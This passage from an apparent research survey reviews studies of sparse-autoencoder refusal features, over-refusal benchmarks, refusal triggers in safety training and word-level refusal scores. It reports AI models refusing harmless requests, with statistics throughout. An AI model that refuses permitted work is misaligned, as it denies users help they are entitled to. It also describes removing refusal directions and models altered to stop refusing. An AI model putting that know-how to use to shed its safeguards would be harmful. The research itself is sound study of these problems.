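Refusal is a more practical case, because developers might want to increase it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer and had the model refuse one plainly harmful request. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped candidates from this group to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals most consistently.

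They then clamped that feature to 10 and to 12, and compared the results with those from telling the model, in a system prompt, to consider safety before answering. WildGuard is a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them framed as role play. XSTest's harmless prompts contain words that also occur in harmful ones, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

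| Measure | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

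Raising the feature's clamped value from 10 to 12 increased the model's refusal rate by 5 percentage points on harmful WildGuard prompts and by 28 points on harmless ones. The refusals of harmless prompts don't show that the feature misfires on them, because the clamp holds the feature at 10 or 12 whatever the prompt contains.

The loss of accuracy has a different cause from the over-refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. The safety prompt led to more refusals on XSTest than steering did but barely changed accuracy, so a model can over-refuse without losing ability.

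Clamping a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, reduced accuracy on some benchmarks more than clamping the refusal feature did. With the philosophy feature clamped, the model also claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from clamping itself rather than from anything special about refusal.

The damage depends largely on the strength of the clamp. With feature 22373 and a second refusal feature both clamped at 4, GSM8K accuracy was 84.5%, slightly above the unsteered model's. With both at 12, GSM8K accuracy fell to 8.3%, and MMLU accuracy was 26.0%, about chance for four options.

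A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%, and refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts rose from 3.1% to 11.9%. The paper also reports that refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 8% to 60.65%, but the second figure is probably a copying error. It matches the GSM8K score in the same row, and no whole number of refusals out of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts comes to 60.65%.

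### Refusal features in two Qwen3 models

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They chose one refusal feature in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and another in the 4-billion-parameter model, and added each feature's decoder direction at every token except the first. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused. The Alpaca prompts are ordinary instructions.

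| Harmless prompts | 1.7B, unsteered | 1.7B, steered | 4B, unsteered | 4B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.4% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 51.6% |
| WildGuard | 4.3% | 18.3% | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Alpaca | 0.9% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 28.5% |

Every prompt received the same amount of steering, but in the larger model refusals rose more on XSTest, whose prompts contain alarming words, than on Alpaca (48 percentage points against 28). This would be expected if words like "kill" had already moved the model part of the way towards refusing, whether through a misfire of this feature or through others. In the smaller model, though, XSTest had the smallest rise of the three prompt sets, 5 points against 10 on Alpaca. Because the two models' results differ in direction, the comparison is suggestive at best.

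When He and colleagues steered with a random feature as a control, refusals nearly vanished, even on harmful requests that the unsteered model had often declined. They take this to confirm that the choice of feature matters. The result also suggests that steering this way in almost any direction can disrupt the model. If so, some of the target feature's effects may be disruption too, which makes the control less informative.

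Their way of counting refusals can't settle the question. It counts any response that contains one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", so a helpful answer and a string of nonsense both count as not refusing. This matters most at high coefficients. Refusals of harmful requests peaked at coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5 and then fell almost to zero, which He and colleagues attribute to the push overwhelming the model's internal representations. They ran their main experiments at the peak. (Coefficients from different studies aren't comparable, because models and SAEs differ in the scale of their activations.)

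### 250 features at their natural averages

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, kept each feature at a value it could plausibly reach. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and an SAE on layer 20. Using a handful of prompts of each type, they picked the 250 features that fired most strongly on harmful requests compared with neutral questions, and another 250 in the same way for questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. They then asked the model 50 harmless questions with one set or the other clamped, holding each feature at its average activation on the type of prompt it was picked for.

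The unsteered model refused none of the neutral questions. It refused 8 of 50 with the harmful-request features clamped and 7 of 50 with the self-reference features clamped. As a control, three random choices of features were clamped at a matched magnitude on the same 50 questions. This produced no refusals in 150 trials, so clamping at that magnitude evidently doesn't cause refusals by itself.

The wording of the refusals also fits the features. With the harmful-request features clamped, the model wouldn't explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". With the self-reference features clamped, it answered the same question by saying it was a language model and couldn't personally learn anything. Such a reply is more a deflection than a refusal, but the phrase-based count doesn't distinguish between the two.

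GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, also graded how fully each answer complied, on a scale from 0 to 5. The harmful-request features lowered the grade by 1.40 (95% interval 0.30 to 2.60). The self-reference features lowered it by 0.90, but the interval for that estimate includes zero. The refusal rates are also imprecise because there were only 50 questions. A rate of 8 out of 50, for example, has a 95% interval of about 8% to 29%.

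Of the refusal experiments here, this one comes closest to showing what misfires could do, because it turns on features that accompany harmful requests while the model reads harmless ones. But it turns on 250 features at once, whereas this SAE normally has about 91 active on a token, and it keeps each one on even if that feature would normally fire on only some harmful requests. A word like "kill" would presumably activate far fewer. The experiment shows that a large group of features can cause over-refusal near their natural strength, but not whether one or two misfiring features could.

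### Predicting side effects before steering

The studies so far found the side effects by steering and then looking at the damage. Duan tried to predict them from properties of the feature that can be computed before steering. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models by adding one unit of the feature's decoder direction at the last token of a short Wikipedia text. The texts for each feature included some on which it fires strongly, some on which it fires weakly or not at all, and some chosen at random.

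One measure was stability, or whether the push changes the output in the same way in different texts. If Δ**ℓ**ₙ is the change in the logits on text *n*, and $\overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}$ is the average change over all *N* texts, then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\big(\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_n,\ \overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}\big)$$

A value of 1 means the push always has an effect in the same direction, and a value near 0 means its effects have little in common. The other measure, collateral, is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

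There were four groups of predictors:

- the geometry of the feature's directions, including how close its decoder direction lies to those of other features (crowding);
- how often and how strongly the feature fires;
- which other features fire along with it;
- its direct-logit footprint, meaning how much its decoder direction would change the logits if nothing came between it and the output.

These should work because a small push α along **d** changes a later feature *j* by about α(**g**ⱼ · **d**), where **g**ⱼ is the direction that feature *j* is most sensitive to. A decoder direction in a crowded area is likely to overlap with many such directions, so steering along it is likely to disturb many features.

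Duan fitted a linear model to some of the features and used it to predict values for the rest, leaving out predictors based on activation strength. The first two columns of numbers show the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Duan also ran a test on new texts, comparing features predicted to be clean with features predicted to be messy. The last two columns give the averages for each group, with the clean group first. In these columns, stability ignores the sign of the cosine, and collateral is divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

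| Model | Stability, correlation | Collateral, correlation | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral per effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | **0.610**, 0.538 | **3.49**, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | **0.879**, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174, 0.214 | **0.433**, 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220, 0.212 | **0.209**, 0.281 |

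Bold marks a statistically significant advantage for the features predicted to be clean. Only GPT-2 Small has one on both measures, and its advantage on collateral is not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, choosing the group predicted to be clean cut collateral by about a quarter, and the two groups had almost the same overall effect on the output. In Gemma, the reduction was only 4%, and the groups' overall effects differed slightly in size.

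The best single predictor varies by model. For collateral, it was crowding in GPT-2 Small (correlation 0.47) and the direct-logit footprint in Pythia and Llama. Screening features in a new model would therefore require steering a few hundred of them first to learn which properties matter there.

Crowding may also make a feature easier to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest coefficient that raised refusals by 10 percentage points on a fixed set of 100 prompts. Features in crowded areas tended to need smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and weaker correlations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. If two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.3, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 3 along the other, and neighbours that promote refusal add to the effect. The same overlap would also push neighbours unrelated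 to refusal. Features that need a smaller coefficient might therefore have more side effects, although the smaller push would offset some of this. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work.

These predictions concern side effects in general. None of Duan's predictors measures how well a feature fits its label, so they don't show whether steering works worse with a feature that fires on the wrong words. The collateral count also includes changes a user might want, such as an increase in a later espresso feature when a coffee feature is raised.

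### Separating misfires from excessive force

Harm from steering too strongly should grow with the coefficient, appear with unrelated features as well, and include broken text or wrong answers on unrelated tasks. Harm from a misfire should appear at the feature's natural strength and only on inputs that trigger it. The accuracy losses in Phi-3 Mini fit the first description well. The over-refusal in that model, like the bridge in the love story, fits neither, because the clamp produced the feature's usual effect on prompts where nobody wanted it.

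Counting broken outputs separately from refusals also helps. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) does this because a method that merely damages the model should produce more incoherent text, not more normal refusals. With its method, 91.2% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals and 2.8% were incoherent or cut short. These results are good evidence that the method doesn't merely damage the model, but they don't measure over-refusal because the prompts were harmful.

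Khan and colleagues discarded outputs that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were very improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of outputs. The filter keeps nonsense out of the refusal rate, but the rate then describes only the remaining outputs, so a steering coefficient that ruins a quarter of the answers can still look effective.

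Of the refusal studies, Khindkar and Povarova's separates the two causes best, because it has natural values for each feature and a random control that left the model's willingness to answer intact. O'Brien and colleagues can show that the loss of accuracy isn't hidden refusal, but they can't show how much a misfire contributes to over-refusal. The study by He and colleagues can't separate disruption from the feature's own effect, because its random control disrupted the model and its phrase count doesn't detect broken text.

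All three turned features up on every prompt, whereas a misfire happens on particular words in an unsteered model. A direct test would start with harmless prompts that the unsteered model refuses and on which a refusal feature fires at a word like "kill". Researchers could set the feature to zero at that word alone and count how many of the prompts the model then answers. They could then compare that count with the count after zeroing a different feature that fires just as strongly at the same word. If the answers don't change, either the misfire had no effect on the refusals or other features were carrying the same signal.

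## How refusal training ties refusal to harmless words

Models also refuse harmless requests without steering. Clamping a refusal feature produces refusals on prompts of every kind, but ordinary over-refusal mostly affects prompts that share wording with harmful ones. The usual explanation is that safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals. The harmless wording in those requests appears with a refusal just as often as the harmful part does, so the model can learn to refuse in response to either.

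### XSTest, OR-Bench and recent refusal rates

XSTest has 250 handwritten harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. It also has harmful prompts that use the same alarming words, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts that seem unsafe but aren't, spread across ten categories. Many studies use only OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of 1,319 prompts that remain difficult for strong models. OR-Bench also includes 655 harmful prompts to check whether a model has simply stopped refusing.

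*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on both sets of harmless prompts in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the 250 XSTest prompts (one to seven prompts) and 6.2% to 32.8% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. For Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

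These models now have similarly low refusal rates on XSTest. But the test has been public for years, and developers may have trained on similar prompts, so the low rates don't prove that models have stopped reacting to alarming words. OR-Bench-Hard's prompts, by contrast, were chosen because they are hard, so its refusal rates overstate how often people meet refusals in ordinary use.

Some specialists face far more refusals of legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, and three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests. Across all its prompts, including some with possible harmful uses, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Every model received the same prompts, so this range reflects differences between the models. These rates don't show whether particular words caused the refusals.

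### How harmless wording comes to predict refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. The request is harmful because it involves deception, but it also contains the harmless phrases "Create a video" and "Can you help me". A model that learns to refuse the request may come to associate these phrases with refusing too. Xue and colleagues call such wording a refusal trigger.

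A toy model with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability of refusal depends on one weight for the deception and another for the request to make a video:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(-2 + w_{\text{deception}} + w_{\text{video}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A cue adds its weight to the total only when it appears in the request. If the two cues always appear together in training and both weights start at zero, each training step raises them by the same amount. Once both reach 3, the harmful request has a total of 4 after adding the baseline of −2, and the model refuses it 98% of the time. A harmless request for a video contains only one of the cues, so its total is 1, and the model refuses it 73% of the time. The model refuses a request for a recipe, which contains neither cue, only 12% of the time.

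Adding recipes to the training data wouldn't correct the weight for videos, because no recipe contains that cue. Adding harmless video requests with helpful answers would lower it, and the weight for deception would then have to rise for the model to keep refusing the harmful request. With a weight of 6 for deception and 0 for videos, the model still refuses the harmful request 98% of the time, but refuses the harmless video request only 12% of the time. A language model is much more complicated, but by the same reasoning, harmless training data should help most when it shares wording with the harmful data.

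### Testing refusal triggers

To extract triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and drop the harm. They then gave GPT-4o the rewritten request and repeated the extraction if the model didn't answer helpfully. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". Each trigger in this study is therefore a whole harmless request, so it is hard to tell which of its words matter.

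GPT-4o also reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 keeps every event and changes only the phrasing, level 2 may drop one element, and level 3 may drop several. At level 3, the filing cabinet request becomes a question about how to safely obtain documents from an office environment.

The researchers then gave models safety training and measured how often they refused these requests. The training loss has one part for harmful requests paired with refusals and another for harmless requests paired with answers:

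$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{answer})$$

Here ℓ is small when the model gives the desired response a high probability, and α sets the balance between the two parts. One model was a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had already altered to stop refusing. The other was the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which the researchers trained on refusals that follow a short compliant opening. The table shows refusal rates before and after training with α = 0.2.

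| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The models refuse less often as the wording moves away from the harmful original. Level 1 makes almost no difference, which suggests that the models respond more to the events described than to the exact words. Llama 2 already refused the closest versions more often before this training, so part of its pattern must have come from earlier training.

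With α = 1, Llama 3 refused every original trigger and 96% of the level 3 versions. This is weak evidence that the triggers caused the refusals, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything.

Xue and colleagues also looked at hidden states, the vectors a model computes inside its layers. They gave Llama 2, after training with α = 1, harmless questions from Koala, a collection of chatbot dialogues. For each question, they compared the vector at the final token with the vectors for the triggers, averaged the cosine similarity from the 15th layer onwards, and kept the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. The questions the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the questions it answered were.

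This fits the trigger account, but it could have another cause. Vectors at the final token may also encode that the model is about to refuse, and after this training the model refused 95% of the triggers. Any question it was about to refuse might therefore resemble the triggers, whatever its wording. Repeating the comparison with hidden states from before the safety training would help show which explanation is right.

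### Training on harmless versions of harmful requests

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues propose using the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows refusal rates for the altered Llama 3, rounded to whole percentages, after ordinary fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The JailbreakBench set has a harmless half and a harmful half.

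| Requests | Before | Fine-tuning, Alpaca | Fine-tuning, triggers | Reinforcement, Alpaca | Reinforcement, triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: Koala | 5% | 57% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Harmless: JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Harmless: GSM8K | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless: SQL questions | 1% | 99% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Harmless: OR-Bench-Hard | 17% | 100% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
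| Harmful: SORRY-Bench | 14% | 99% | 92% | 92% | 75% |
| Harmful: JailbreakBench | 20% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| Harmful: HEx-PHI | 15% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% |

Using triggers instead of Alpaca greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests, but also reduced refusals of harmful ones. This second reduction was largest with reinforcement learning, where the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 8% to 25%. All these figures come from a search for stock refusal phrases, so they don't measure how useful the unrefused answers would be to someone with harmful aims.

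A version of Qwen2.5 7B that had also been altered to stop refusing gave similar results after fine-tuning. It refused 99.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard when fine-tuned with Alpaca and 51.6% when fine-tuned with triggers. It refused 99.6% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests with Alpaca and 95.2% with triggers.

Xue and colleagues write that their method makes refusals of harmless requests rarer than they were before safety training. With ordinary fine-tuning, none of the ten scores for the two models is lower than before. Llama 3 still refused more than half of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 17% at the start.

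Triggers also can't easily explain why fine-tuning with Alpaca made Llama 3 refuse 96% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which have little in common with harmful requests. Xue and colleagues suggest that technical words such as "inject" and "drop" help explain the large gains on mathematics and code. This explanation is plausible for database questions but not for school mathematics.

The model may instead have learned to answer requests that look like Alpaca's and refuse everything else. Training on the triggers would remove this shortcut as well, because the harmless examples would then resemble the harmful ones in style. This explanation fits the reinforcement learning results less well, because the model trained that way with Alpaca refused none of the mathematics problems but still refused 98% of OR-Bench-Hard.

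The harmless examples apparently need to stay very close to the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues built them from level 2 rewordings, Llama 3 refused 55% of the Koala questions, nearly as many as with Alpaca and far more than the 21% it refused with the original triggers. But it also refused more of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests, 97% instead of 92%.

### A refusal score for every word

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured the effect of single words in eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In each model, they first looked for a direction along which harmful words move the residual stream.

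They paired 24 harm words with neutral words of similar length, such as "bomb" with "garden" and "illegal" with "compass", and added each word to the end of 96 prompts. They then read the residual stream in a late layer, at the last two tokens before the model's answer. For prompt *p* and word pair *w*, the difference is

$$\mathbf{D}_{pw} = \mathbf{h}(p + \text{harm word}) - \mathbf{h}(p + \text{neutral word})$$

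The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions have in common, including the effect of adding any word. The direction **m** is the average of all 2,304 differences. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model used to develop the method, the average difference for 21 of the 24 harm words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with **m**. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade".

To score other words, they added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and measured how far the word moved the residual stream along **m**:

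$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{48\,\sigma}\sum_{p} \hat{\mathbf{m}} \cdot \big[\mathbf{h}(p + w) - \mathbf{h}(p)\big]$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{m}}$ is **m** scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the same measurement over the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. They used eight prompts for each of the other seven models.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. Not all of these words are harmful in themselves. The top ten in Qwen3.5-4B include "erotic". A second scoring, based on ordinary prompts, put "antisemitic" and "penises" in the top ten, although historians and doctors need such words. "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" also scored high in the second scoring, but adding them to a prompt did not change the refusal rate.

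Words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", are at the other end. The researchers had guessed that words like "educational" or "professional" would make refusal less likely, but none of the six kinds of word they tried did.

A word's score also depends on the prompts the researchers add it to. "Hack" scored above 99% of words on prompts that the model tends to refuse, but above only 49% on ordinary ones. For "bomb", the figures were 97% and 70%. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.32, so neither set is a fixed measure of how strongly the model reacts to a word.

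### How well the scores predict refusals

The researchers chose 40 words from across the range of scores and added them to new prompts that each model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, the lowest-scoring words reduced refusals by 16.5 percentage points and the highest-scoring words increased them by 36.7 points. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect was 0.92 in that model and between 0.54 and 0.96 in the other seven.

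High-scoring words can also cause refusals of prompts that were almost never refused without them. Ten words from the top of the second list, added to 20 ordinary prompts, produced refusal rates of 25.5% to 57.5%. Neutral words of similar length mostly produced rates of 2% or less. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A slur at the end of a prompt may seem to change what the user wants, so these refusals aren't clear cases of a model misreading a harmless request.

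In a test closer to ordinary use, Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring content word in harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts with a low-scoring synonym. Refusal rates fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word whose score was near zero lowered them by only 1 to 5 points.

The scores are more useful for finding the word to replace than for choosing its replacement. Replacing the word with a random synonym from the same list lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points, and using the lowest-scoring synonym lowered them by only 2 to 8 more. The difference in score between the two words barely predicted the size of the effect on a given prompt.

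Many of the synonyms also changed the request. One language model classified only 33% of the rewritten prompts as asking for the same thing as the originals, and another classified 53% that way. Among the prompts that both models classified as the same request, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points. Wording seems to matter even when the request stays the same, although no person has checked the models' classifications.

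Phrases can trigger refusal as much as single words can. Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases such as "what steps" or "without getting caught" from 57 harmless prompts, and refusals fell by 4 to 50 points across the models. "What steps" resembles "Can you help me", which Xue and colleagues regard as a possible trigger. "Without getting caught" implies wrongdoing, so deleting it changes the request.

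Context affects how the models respond to words. "Kill" has the highest score in both the harmless and the harmful XSTest prompts that contain it, but the full prompts differ along **m**. A randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along **m** than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 94% of the time.

Jordan's results also suggest that words explain only part of over-refusal. Jordan took 265 cases in which a commercial model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The model then answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. The rewrites probably kept many of the same words, so the kind of help a user asks for must matter too.

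Neither Xue and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. Their evidence concerns whole hidden states and a dense direction, which can combine many features, so it doesn't show that any particular feature misfires. Zhang and colleagues also say they haven't shown that safety training creates the direction or the word scores. Xue and colleagues' experiments are the better evidence on that point.

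### What sparse autoencoder studies add

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the features behind refusals in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer they took the ten features whose decoder directions were closest to a refusal direction. They then estimated how much each affected the start of the answer and kept the twenty with the largest effect.

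They did this for seven kinds of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared for every kind, and the researchers called these refusal features. Features that appeared for only some kinds seemed to represent harmful subjects, such as violence or drugs, and the researchers called these harm features. Harm features often fire on words for those subjects. In a request to build a bomb, for example, one might fire on "bomb" and lead to a refusal later in the prompt.

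To test this link, they multiplied the harm features' activations by −3 and measured the refusal features at the tokens that close the user's message. As a control, they did the same to a hundred times as many randomly chosen features.

| Model | Refusal features reduced by | Same, random features | Fall in probability of "I" | Same, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
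| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The probability of "I" is a proxy for refusal because these models often begin refusals with phrases like "I cannot". The result is good evidence that harm features influence refusal features. When Yeo and colleagues held Llama's refusal features at their original values, changing the harm features had little effect on its refusals, so the harm features seem to act mostly through the refusal features.

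The requests in this experiment really were harmful, so the harm features fired correctly and the result isn't yet evidence about misfires. The same mechanism could cause over-refusal if a violence feature fired on "kill" in a question about Python, but the experiment doesn't include such questions. Multiplying the features by −3 also takes them outside their natural range, so the size of the effect may differ in normal use.

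Zhang and colleagues' results fit this two-stage account. In Qwen3.5-4B, the effect of a harm word at its own position was mostly specific to that word and predicted refusals poorly. The effect shared by all harm words appeared at the tokens just before the answer and came mostly from later layers. A misfire could therefore happen when a harm feature fires on a harmless word or when a refusal feature fires at the end of the prompt.

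Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, found a case closer to an actual misfire. They calculated which early-layer features most affect the refusal direction for a given prompt. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a "sexual content" feature. Hugging isn't normally sexual, so the feature may have responded to a loosely related word, but whether this was a mistake depends on what else the prompt asked. One example also can't show how common such cases are.

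Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied the later stage in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the features active just before the model answers across eleven sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful prompts, others contained prompts that were incomplete or asked for something the model can't do, and one contained harmless prompts from XSTest. Many refusal features were common to several kinds of refusal, while others affected the style of the reply. But they selected features by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, leaving out harmless prompts that it refused. They also didn't look at the input words, so they can't tell which words trigger a refusal.

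### What it costs to reduce over-refusal

If mistaken and justified refusals use the same features just before the answer, weakening those features should reduce both. Joad and colleagues found this when they removed the direction for safety refusals from every layer of three models. Over-refusal fell almost to zero, but refusals of harmful requests collapsed as well. The models still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests, but these refusals are closer to knowledge abstention than to safety refusals.

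A smaller change has fewer side effects but is also less effective. Zhang and colleagues subtracted multiples of **m** at the last two tokens before the answer in Qwen3.5-4B. Because **m** is the average shift that the harm words cause, the smaller changes are close to the shifts that occur in normal use.

| Amount subtracted | Harmless OR-Bench-Hard refused | Harmful OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|
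| None | 88.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.5 × **m** | 85.7% | 98.0% |
| 3 × **m** | 67.1% | 94.5% |

Even the largest change left two-thirds of the harmless prompts refused. Refusals of harmless prompts fell about five times as much as refusals of harmful ones, perhaps because the harmful prompts lie further along **m** and need a larger push before the model answers. On a separate test of how harmful the answers were, the average score moved by no more than 0.035 at any strength, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to the starting score of 0.063.

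Training on the triggers made a larger difference to over-refusal, but Xue and colleagues measured its drawbacks mainly on models already altered to stop refusing. Commercial models get much more varied training, so the drawbacks could be smaller or larger for them.

Some loss of refusals may be hard to avoid, because sensitivity to alarming words also contributes to justified refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that all eight models also refused harmful requests less often when the wording was milder. A model that learns to ignore alarming words therefore loses some protection unless it also learns to recognise the harmful request itself.

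## Tests that separate a concept from its cue words

A violence feature that fires on "kill" may be responding to violence or only to the word. Ordinary text rarely shows which, because the two usually occur together. A useful test needs texts that contain one without the other. How much the test can show depends on how rare the concept is.

### Why rare concepts produce mostly false firings

Suppose a concept applies to 1 token in 10,000, and its feature fires on 90% of those tokens and on 0.1% of all others. In a million tokens, the concept applies to 100, and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Only 90 of its 1,090 firings are correct, or about 8%. In general,

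$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of tokens to which the concept applies, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of other tokens on which the feature fires. For a precision of 90%, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

A test with equal numbers of concept tokens and other tokens hides this problem, because π is then one half and the same feature would have a precision of 99.9%. Random sampling doesn't help much either. Showing with 95% confidence that *f* is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tokens without a misfire. That is feasible for Arabic script, which a program can check, but not for coffee, where a person would have to read the tokens.

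Testing the words most likely to cause trouble is much quicker, but this gives a misfire rate for those words, which the tester has to combine with how common they are. If the feature fires on 80% of the uses of a look-alike word, and that word makes up 1 token in 50,000, it adds 16 misfires per million tokens. If the feature also fires correctly 90 times per million tokens, that one word lowers precision to 85%, even if the feature never misfires on anything else.

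### A test for one feature

To test a coffee feature, someone could write three sets of sentences:

- **The concept without the word**, such as orders for an espresso or a flat white.
- **The word without the concept**, such as a description of a glass coffee table.
- **Look-alike words**, such as "coffin" and "coffers".

The test also needs some ordinary sentences about coffee to show how strongly the feature normally fires. The pattern of results then indicates what the feature responds to.

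| What the feature responds to | Concept without the word | Word without the concept | Look-alike words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| The concept, with a leak | Fires | Silent or weak | Weak |
| The word | Silent | Strong | Silent |
| The letters | Silent | Strong | Strong |

A wrong label can produce other patterns, and these sentences may not reveal the error. A feature for hot drinks would look like a good coffee feature unless it was also tested on tea, so the tester should add a few neighbouring concepts.

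The test should record the activation on the word in question, because the highest value in the sentence might come from another word. Each look-alike should appear both alone and after a revealing context, since feature 18/9463 seemed to fire on a lone "Coffin" but not on "They lowered the coffin". Twenty sentences per set are enough to find a common fault but not to rule out a rarer one. If none of the twenty activates the feature, the true activation rate could still be as high as 14%.

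"The word without the concept" is the hardest set to write when the concept is a concrete noun. The phrase "coffee table" is still related to coffee, so if a coffee feature fires weakly on it, the result is hard to interpret. The set is easier to write for an abstract behaviour such as reasoning, because a text can include "therefore" or "wait" without containing any reasoning.

### How Ma and colleagues chose their candidates

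Ma and colleagues ran tests of this kind on features that seemed to represent reasoning. Based on Theorem 3.1, they expected many of these features to follow cue words. They used 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a way of ranking features. The 14 main configurations cover three layers each of Gemma 3 4B and 12B and one layer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with two sets of reasoning texts for each layer.

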